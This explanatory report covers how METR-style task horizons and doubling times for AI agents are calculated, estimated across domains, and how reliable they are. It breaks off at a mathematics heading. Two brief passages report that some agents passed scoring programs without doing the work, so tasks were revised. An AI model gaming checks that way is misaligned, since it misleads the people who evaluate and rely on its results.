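# How fast AI agents' task horizons grow in different domains, and whether ease of checking explains the differences

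## What a task horizon measures and how its doubling time is calculated

A task horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. An AI agent is a language model that carries out instructions by running commands on a computer and reading the output until it submits a result. If an agent succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, its 50% horizon is one hour. METR, a research non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and calls it the time horizon.

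METR needed such a measure because ordinary benchmarks can't track progress over many years. Questions hard enough to test a current model are too hard for a model from five years earlier, and percentage scores on different sets of questions can't be compared directly. Human working time provides a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses it to put GPT-2, a 2019 model with a 50% horizon of about 2 seconds, on the same chart as o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Over that period, the longest horizon of any available model doubled roughly every seven months, an interval called the doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that growth in software was still rapid in November 2026, and harder to measure.

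All of this describes software and research work. Horizons in other domains, or kinds of work with their own task sets, can differ by orders of magnitude. Domains also differ in verifiability, which is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check a result. Ease of checking might explain why agents improve faster at some kinds of work than at others, but testing that idea requires knowing how far to trust horizons and doubling times, which differ considerably in reliability.

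### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning, cyber security and reasoning tasks, which take a person from a minute to 30 hours. One HCAST task, which takes about 56 minutes, is to infer from examples how to convert data between two formats and write a program that does it. The last seven were eight-hour machine learning problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. A program scores every task in the suite, so they are all among the easier ones to check.

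To estimate how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt it under the same instructions as the agents. It records their screens and offers bonuses for success and speed. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean, which suits the data because people's times on a task are spread more evenly in ratios than in minutes. Using the arithmetic mean instead would lengthen the average task by about 25%, as METR (2026) noted in a January post on the measure's limitations.

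The time estimates leave out failed human attempts. Kwa and colleagues justified this by arguing that many contractors failed for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as missing expertise, boredom, or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to guess early and move on. Leaving out failures biases the estimates, because on the longer tasks often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and the people who succeeded were probably quicker than the average contractor would have been. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors as if they were agents, the human 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because so many contractors failed for the reasons above.

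Some tasks have no usable human time, so an expert's estimate is used instead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite as estimated this way. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. When METR released the suite in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the human times that matter most for measuring the strongest agents are largely expert estimates.

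METR then runs each model several times on every one of the same tasks (about eight times in the 2025 paper). The model works within a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages the loop of action and response. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work.

For each agent METR then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

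$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the task's human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, both sides are zero, which means success and failure are equally likely. Each time *t* doubles, the log-odds fall by *b*. METR uses natural logarithms, which makes its slope about 1.44 times larger but gives the same curve. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not dominate the result.

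### The 80% horizon and the slope

At a success rate of 80% the odds are four to one, and the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. Putting that into the equation gives the 80% horizon:

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-1.39/b}$$

The slope therefore fixes the ratio between the two horizons, and the ratio reveals the slope. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five is 2.32 doublings, so *b* is 1.39 divided by 2.32, or about 0.6. (A ratio of four implies 0.69 and a ratio of six implies 0.54.)

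With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little under half, so the success rate falls gradually, with no sharp drop at the horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

The 50% and 80% horizons are also not independent measurements, because both come from one curve with two parameters. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, and replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this strictly improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A logistic curve assigns almost no chance of failure to very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them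 flatten the whole curve, which widens the gap between the two horizons. Before the change, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about ten times its 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope near 0.4. It is hard to say how much of that shallower slope reflects the model's performance and how much reflects the fit. METR found that a single slope shared by all agents predicted results on held-out tasks better than a separate slope for each, and Nguyen and Fithian replicated this.

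Critics disagree about whether the published 80% horizons are too long or too short. Most of the alternative curves that METR tried gave longer horizons, up to twice as long for recent models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis with a Bayesian model, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty. The 50% horizon is safer for comparing growth, though the choice affects the doubling time less than the horizon's length. Kwa and colleagues obtained a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%.

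### What a horizon is not

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often read it as the time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each task also has to be a single coherent piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

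Human working time also depends on how familiar the person is with the work. METR's contractors are skilled, but they start each task without prior context. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another issue took the maintainer 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and produced a fix that still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

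The agents' success rates on these issues matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. So a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer than by someone who knows the project. If maintainers were generally 5 to 18 times faster, it would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. That is a large assumption, since the experiment covered only a handful of issues in a single repository.

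### Calculating a doubling time

Given two agents with horizons *h*₁ and *h*₂, released Δ days apart, the doubling time is the number of days divided by the number of doublings:

$$D = \frac{\Delta}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

METR's January 2026 table gives a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) dates the release of Opus 4.5 to 24 November 2025, 273 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, in that time, so the doubling time is about 113 days.

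If the calculation starts instead from OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with a horizon of 214 minutes, it covers only 109 days and 0.58 of a doubling up to Opus 4.5, which gives a doubling time of about 188 days. This doesn't show that progress slowed in the autumn of 2025, because the gap between the two models is small compared with the uncertainty in either. METR's 95% interval is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5.

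In the same January release, METR published its older estimates, from the 170-task suite, next to the new ones. Applying the formula to both sets provides a check and gives these results.

| Pair of models | Days apart | Horizons on the old suite | Doubling time | Horizons on the new suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 56 to 289 min | 115 days | 60 to 320 min | 113 days |
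| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 164 | 56 to 138 min | 126 days | 60 to 214 min | 89 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 138 to 289 min | 102 days | 214 to 320 min | 188 days |

Growth seems to speed up after GPT-5 on the old suite but slow sharply on the new one, even though the models are the same. The result for the two models furthest apart barely changes between suites.

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using the models that led the field when they came out rather than just a pair, and converts the slope into a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust the trend more than any single horizon because measurement errors are shared across models. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon together.

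The estimate still depends heavily on the starting year. In its January release, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which correspond to yearly growth by factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. A domain with data only from 2024 onwards could therefore seem to be growing faster than one with data from 2019, even if both had grown at the same rate throughout.

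The amount of progress in a doubling also varies with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty for an AI from the data, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This may be partly because human times on short tasks include overhead. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

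### How much error the trend can absorb

METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is the most direct test of how this affects the results. It reanalyzes METR's data and accounts for uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

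The horizons themselves were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is plausible, since METR's own March estimate of the spread between individual attempts is a factor of about 2.2 for one standard deviation. The reanalysis is one person's forum post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, though the code is public.

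The main result is unsurprising, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 leaves the ratio *h*₂/*h*₁ in the formula, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend.

One such error would arise if stronger people took on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler raises but could not test. METR's times for long tasks would then be too short, and true growth would be faster than the published trend. If the tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon would take an ordinary contractor twice as long as METR's figures, while the figures for one-hour tasks are accurate, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 falls from 113 days to 80. If METR's figures for the long tasks are instead twice as long as they should be, the doubling time rises to 193 days.

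METR's March post suggests that the lengths of long tasks are overestimated, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. But capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, which would lengthen the 113-day doubling time to about 125 days at most. Underestimation has not been ruled out, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for it.

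## Estimating task horizons outside software

METR could measure horizons in software because it paid people to attempt the same tasks as the agents. Few researchers have done this for other kinds of work. Estimates for mathematics or driving usually start from scores on benchmarks built for other purposes, and use human times that the benchmarks' makers recorded or that someone guessed later.

The choice of domain can greatly change the estimated task horizon. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho (2025) reports Tamay Besiroglu's calculation of what METR's analysis would have found if it had used chess. Chess computers would have had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s and decades today. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, and nobody knows how well people would play if they had ten years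 per game. Still, the programs of the 1990s could do almost nothing besides play chess, so a long horizon in one domain is poor evidence about any other.

### METR's comparison of 2025

In 2025 Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who devised the task-horizon measure, posted in a forum thread a comparison of METR's software tasks with five other sources of data. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, AIME is a mathematics contest for school students, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Video-MME is a set of questions about videos. The fifth source was data on disengagements of Tesla's self-driving system, when a human takes over. Kwa called the results preliminary and warned of possible problems in the data. Readers soon found a unit error that had made the video horizon 60 times too long.

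In the thread, software, driving, science questions, contest mathematics and video all had roughly similar horizons, with software at about an hour and a half. The horizon for computer use was about 100 times shorter. The horizon for contest mathematics had grown about 50-fold in a year, which is 5.6 doublings, or one about every 2 months. Tesla's driving horizon had grown only about 6-fold in three years, which is 2.6 doublings, or one about every 14 months.

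The doubling times for driving and mathematics differ by a factor of 6.5. Some of that difference comes from the periods covered, because the mathematics figure covers only one recent year. But starting METR's software trend in 2023 instead of 2024 lengthens its doubling time by a factor of only about 1.5, so the dates alone can't explain all of it.

METR published the finished comparison in July 2025. Its announcement, which the blogger David Orban quotes, lists nine benchmarks: two for mathematics, two for programming, and one each for science questions, computer use, video, simulated robot arms and Tesla's driving system. The longest horizon was more than 100 times the shortest. Horizons were an hour or more on many of the reasoning and coding benchmarks and about two minutes on computer use.

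METR reported "generally similar rates of improvement", with a median doubling time of about 4 months and a range of 2.5 to 17. A horizon grows 28-fold in a year if it doubles every 2.5 months, but only 1.6-fold if it doubles every 17 months. Horizons in each domain clearly grew by a roughly steady factor, but that factor varied a lot between domains.

Kwa had earlier predicted, in a comment on Ho's essay, that other benchmarks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates". If he is right, domains with shorter horizons trail software by a fixed time. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, so computer use would reach software's current horizon in a little over two years at 4 months per doubling, or in more than nine years at 17 months per doubling. METR has since written more firmly about the gaps than about the growth rates. In its January 2026 post on limitations, METR put the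 horizon for mathematics fairly close to software's and the horizon for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

METR also warned that these estimates were rougher than its software ones. It hadn't run the evaluations itself, and it had to estimate human times and sometimes other key parameters.

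### Correcting for people who fail

Human times are hard to interpret when many people get the answer wrong. A contest problem might take people ten minutes on average, but if only a quarter of them solve it, calling it a ten-minute task makes it sound too easy. In the preliminary thread, Kwa corrected for this by dividing the average human time by the human success rate:

$$t_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{t_{\text{average}}}{q}$$

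Here *q* is the share of people who succeed. With an average time of 10 minutes and a success rate of 25%, the adjusted time is 40 minutes. If randomly chosen people try the problem one after another, it takes an average of four people, at 10 minutes each, to get one correct answer. The adjusted time is therefore the expected human work per success, not the time one person would need, since someone who lacks the key idea may fail however often they try.

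The formula also leaves out the time it takes to recognise the correct answer. For AIME that time is close to zero, because every answer is a whole number that anyone can compare with a key. For a legal opinion or a business plan, an expert would have to read all four attempts to find the good one.

The correction moved contest mathematics closer to the other domains in Kwa's comparison. METR's software times, by contrast, leave out failed attempts. According to Ho, METR's contractors succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of one-hour tasks. The same correction would barely change the four-second tasks but would turn the one-hour tasks into two-hour tasks.

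The correction would have little effect on the growth rate. Going from four seconds to one hour takes 9.8 doublings and going to two hours takes 10.8, so the doubling time would shorten by about 9%. The effect on the horizons themselves is larger, because a comparison that corrects mathematics but not software could be wrong by a factor of two. That error is small next to the 100-fold gap for computer use, but it matters among the domains with horizons near one hour.

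METR has described another way to count failures, called survival analysis. It would treat a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than three hours, which would also lengthen the measured times.

### Working back from one score

The usual method requires an agent's results on both short and long tasks. For GPQA, Kwa had results for individual questions from Epoch AI, so he could plot a model's success against human time and find where the curve crossed 50%. In the preliminary data, the curve for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed 50% at about 110 minutes. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, however, and one number can't determine a curve with two parameters, so anyone estimating a horizon from it has to assume the slope.

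Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people about *t* minutes and the agent succeeds on a share *p* of them. Rearranging the logistic model gives the 50% horizon:

$$h = t \cdot 2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\,b}$$

An agent that scores 85% on 10-minute tasks has success odds of 5.67 to one, or log-odds of 1.73. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its horizon is 1.73/0.6 = 2.9 doublings above 10 minutes, or about 74 minutes. With a slope of 0.3, it is 5.8 doublings above, or about 550 minutes (more than nine hours). Both slopes are plausible, since METR's fits gave about 0.6 for its 2025 models and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6.

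| Score on 10-minute tasks | Horizon with a slope of 0.6 | Horizon with a slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 min | 24 sec |
| 50% | 10 min | 10 min |
| 70% | 27 min | 71 min |
| 85% | 74 min | 550 min |
| 95% | 300 min | 9,000 min |

The slope doesn't affect the horizon estimate when the score is 50%, but it matters more the further the score is from 50%. A benchmark therefore gives a fairly reliable estimate of agents' horizon when they solve about half of it, but almost no information when they have nearly solved it.

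Ho reported that people succeeded on about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, and that the best system in 2025 scored 42.5%. Dividing 112 by 0.73 gives an adjusted human time of 153 seconds. Because the system scored slightly below 50%, its horizon is shorter than that, at 108 seconds with a slope of 0.6 and 76 seconds with a slope of 0.3. Both are reasonably close to METR's figure of about two minutes. A software horizon of an hour and a half is 50 to 70 times as long, so there is a large gap between computer use and software with either slope.

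Benchmarks also mix short and long tasks, which affects the estimated horizon. If half the tasks took one minute and half took 100, the geometric mean would still be 10 minutes. But a score of 85% with a slope of 0.6 would imply a horizon of about 280 minutes instead of 74, because the agent would have to do well on the 100-minute tasks to reach that score.

The slope affects doubling times too. If an agent's log-odds on the same benchmark rise from *L*₁ to *L*₂ over a period Δ, the doubling time is:

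$$D = \frac{b\,\Delta}{L_2 - L_1}$$

The doubling time is proportional to the assumed slope. If a benchmark's best score rises from 50% to 85% in a year, the doubling time is 4.2 months with a slope of 0.6 and 2.1 months with a slope of 0.3. As in software, the doubling time is unaffected if the human time estimates for a whole benchmark are all wrong by the same factor, but an error in the slope changes it. Outside software, the slope is often the parameter with the least data.

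### When length does not predict difficulty

These estimates assume that longer tasks are harder for the agent. Video questions are the clearest exception. Kwa's first chart gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a video horizon of about 5,000 minutes, although no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour. Correcting a unit error reduced this to about 80 minutes. A reader then raised two further objections, and Kwa agreed with both.

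One concerned the human times, which seemed to equal the length of the video, even though people don't need to watch an hour of video to answer one question about it. The reader guessed that a practised person would skim and finish in 5 to 10 minutes. Kwa looked at a question about one of the longer videos and thought it would take about 3 minutes with a searchable transcript. So the same question could count as a 3-minute or a 60-minute task, depending on how the person works.

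The other, more serious objection was that models did about as well on long videos as on short ones. The slope was therefore close to zero, which makes a horizon calculated from it meaningless. With a slope of 0.1, a model that scored 45% on ten-minute questions would have a horizon of 2.5 minutes, and one that scored 55% would have a horizon of 40 minutes. A score of 85% would give 1.7 million minutes, or more than three years.

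In its final announcement, METR accepted that hard programming and contest problems were much harder for models than easy ones, but that questions about long videos weren't much harder than questions about short ones. METR still included Video-MME, the video benchmark, among the nine benchmarks behind its median doubling time.

The same failure can occur within software. METR cites SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent indicator of the hours an engineer would need, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why it didn't predict the model's success.

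Nguyen and Fithian propose a way to check for this before anyone quotes a horizon. They estimate each task's difficulty for AI systems by combining the results of every system that attempted it with a prior expectation for tasks of that human time. They then test what they call predictiveness, which is how closely difficulty follows the logarithm of human time. They compare the fitted curve with a line on which human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. If the curve is much flatter than that line while tasks still differ widely in difficulty, human time is a poor guide to difficulty. METR's 228 software tasks pass comfortably overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian give video questions as an example of a failure.

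Their second condition, comparability, is that equal ratios of human time should correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Software tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes don't meet this condition. If difficulty in computer use also rises little over that range, a modest improvement could raise a two-minute horizon tenfold, and the domain would seem to be catching up with software quickly. Nguyen and Fithian analysed only software, so whether other domains have such a range is an open question. They suggest that for robotics, something other than human time might be a better measure of difficulty.

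*The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes a more general objection. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number, persuading a head of state to end a war and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are all hard in different ways, and the essay questions whether units of time can put them on one scale. This objection affects comparisons of horizon lengths more than comparisons of growth rates. Saying that computer use trails software by a factor of 100 assumes that a minute means much the same in both domains. Comparing growth rates assumes only that longer tasks are harder by a consistent amount within each domain.

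### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest test of that weaker requirement found that it often fails. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 work tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. People with experience of the job gave the answers over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. All the tasks were text-based, and the prompts contained the necessary information.

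Across all models and tasks, the log-odds of an acceptable answer fell by only 0.27 when a task was ten times longer. That is a slope of about 0.08 per doubling. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software data, they got 1.08 per tenfold increase, or about 0.33 per doubling. (This is lower than the 0.6 typical of individual models in METR's 2025 paper, perhaps because a single curve for strong and weak models together is flatter than each model's own.)

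Such a flat curve makes the doubling time very short. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to a little over 70%. With a slope of 0.08, that gain amounts to more than five doublings of the task horizon in 15 months, and Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same gain would be less than one doubling, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve can produce an extremely short doubling time with virtually no additional automation, and they prefer to report the change in success rates.

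The results for stricter standards show why. The doubling time is 2.4 months for work as good as an average employee's and 1.6 months for work better than that, so progress seems fastest on the hardest standard. But the failure rate takes longer to halve on that standard, 3.2 to 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally acceptable work.

Mertens and colleagues also estimated slopes for 22 job families, all measured the same way, so the families can be compared. Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most of them. Even if the improvement in log-odds were identical in every family, doubling times would differ in proportion to the slopes. The last column below gives doubling times under that assumption, scaled from the overall figure of 2.7 months.

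| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope per doubling of length | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 0.12 | 3.9 months |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 0.09 | 2.9 months |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 0.05 | 1.8 months |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 0.04 | 1.4 months |
| Healthcare practitioners | 5,235 | 64.9% | 0.02, not distinguishable from zero | 0.6 months |
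| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | below zero, not distinguishable from zero | none |

The implied doubling times range from under three weeks to nearly four months, even though the models are assumed to improve equally in every row. The sixfold difference between healthcare and personal care therefore doesn't mean that AI is advancing faster in healthcare. In half of the 22 families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of these families have few ratings (farming has 175), so the study could easily have missed a real slope. But healthcare practitioners have over 5,000 ratings, and task length seems to make very little difference there.

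Random errors in estimates of human time flatten any fitted slope, so they could explain the flat curves. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to flatten a slope as steep as METR's to the one they found. The spread METR reports for its own experts' estimates implies a typical error of about a factor of 2. Workers in a survey may well guess less accurately than METR's experts, but an error that large seems unlikely.

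The kind of task is a better explanation, and Mertens and colleagues lean towards it. METR's tasks have definite outcomes, such as finding a particular bug, while a memo or a lesson plan can succeed in many ways. Even computer and mathematical jobs had a slope far below METR's, so subject can't be the whole explanation. The format may matter too, because a long METR task requires hundreds of dependent steps on a computer, whereas every answer in the survey was a single text of at most 700 words. Neither study varied the format while keeping the subject fixed.

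In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) infer how long tasks take people from the results of AI models, rather than timing people on each new benchmark. They criticise METR's cross-domain estimates for relying on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark. Their statistical model estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every AI model, using results from METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks covering software, machine learning, professional work and cyber security. On METR's tasks, which have human times, each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and difficulty explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Liu and colleagues use that relationship to estimate human times for untimed tasks. Their estimates agreed well with the rough time categories that human annotators had given one of the software benchmarks, and the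 resulting doubling time for task horizons is about 6 months.

The method is cheap and seems sound for work that resembles METR's tasks. It can't show whether another domain is harder for AI than its human times suggest, because it calculates those times from the AI's failures. If most models failed a computer-use task that takes a person two minutes, the method would estimate a human time of perhaps an hour or more, and the results would no longer show the 100-fold gap between computer use and software.

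## Software, mathematics and cyber security

In software, mathematics and cyber security, researchers need fewer of these workarounds because they can choose tasks that a program can check, run current models on them directly, and use at least some completion times from people who did the same tasks. Growth rates are therefore best measured in these domains, although the strongest models now solve nearly everything in some of the tests.

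### Software since 2019

In METR's January 2026 release, the doubling time for software gets shorter the later the starting year. Some of that speed-up could come from the tasks, because METR changed its suite at the same time. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors, or agents could pass without doing the work. It also published the doubling times for the old suite:

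| Models released since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth speeds up on both suites, so the new tasks didn't cause the acceleration, though they made the recent rates look faster. The match in the first row is a weak check because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns instead of rerunning those models.

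Part of the change comes from older models having shorter horizons on the new tasks. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old suite and 3.5 minutes on the new one. From that model to Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, the doubling time is 172 days on the old suite and 151 on the new. Updating only GPT-4's horizon gives 155 days, so most of the difference for this pair comes from GPT-4, although Opus 4.5's horizon was also 11% longer on the new suite.

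METR also moved its evaluations from its own software to a framework that the UK AI Security Institute developed. When it ran the same tasks in both, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small part of the overall revision to the move, but shifts of that size equal about one or two months of progress at recent rates, so a model can appear ahead of or behind the trend just because METR ran the tasks again.

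*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post about the January release, estimates that time horizons grow about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024 (doubling times of about 110 and 230 days). The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training when its result is accepted, takes up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing power. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

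### Why the older tasks stopped working above 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This is because METR had few tasks that long. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

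Locating a 50% horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few results. Suppose the 31 long tasks all took people exactly eight hours. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that passed 25 of them would have a horizon of about 42 hours, and one that passed 28 would have a horizon of about 105 hours. Shorter tasks also affect METR's fitted curve, but they give little information about where a strong agent starts to fail.

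METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon was already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was so high because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

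The noise makes short-term growth rates almost meaningless. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier, which implies a doubling time of two months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 66 hours and GPT-5.2's were still six, the doubling time would be about two and a half weeks. If Opus 4.6's were five hours, there would have been no growth. As Lee concluded, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

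METR responded with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, including judgement tasks on which models still trailed people. Strong agents can again fail some of the longer tasks, so the fitted curve can have an upper limit.

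The update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), between METR's January figures for growth since 2023 and since 2024. If that figure is right, software horizons have kept growing about 10-fold a year. It shows no sign of the slowdown that the online post predicted, or of further acceleration.

Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task would be very expensive, so the longest horizons probably rely even more on experts' estimates than earlier ones did.

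### Growth on a company's own research tasks

AI companies have also begun to publish agents' success rates on tasks that their own researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight hours.

Those four numbers are enough for a rough horizon. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the groups are one doubling apart, so the slope is the difference between their log-odds. This gives a slope of 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, and the following horizons:

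| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same results gave a 50% horizon that grew at a rate not far from METR's and an 80% horizon that hardly moved. The success rate rose by a larger factor on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and widened the gap between the two horizons.

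The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more. However, in the newsletter essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks. He estimates about nine minutes for similar tasks at Google. Naam argues that METR-style charts greatly overstate both what agents can do at work and how fast they are improving. He calculates that a METR-style 80% horizon would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

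The gap in length is partly expected, since METR's human times come from people new to the task, and researchers working on their own projects are much faster. His claim about growth depends on which success rate is used, because the 50% horizon doubled in about five months. The type of task matters too, since OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models efficiently. If researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, the measured success rates will understate the agents' progress.

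### Mathematics

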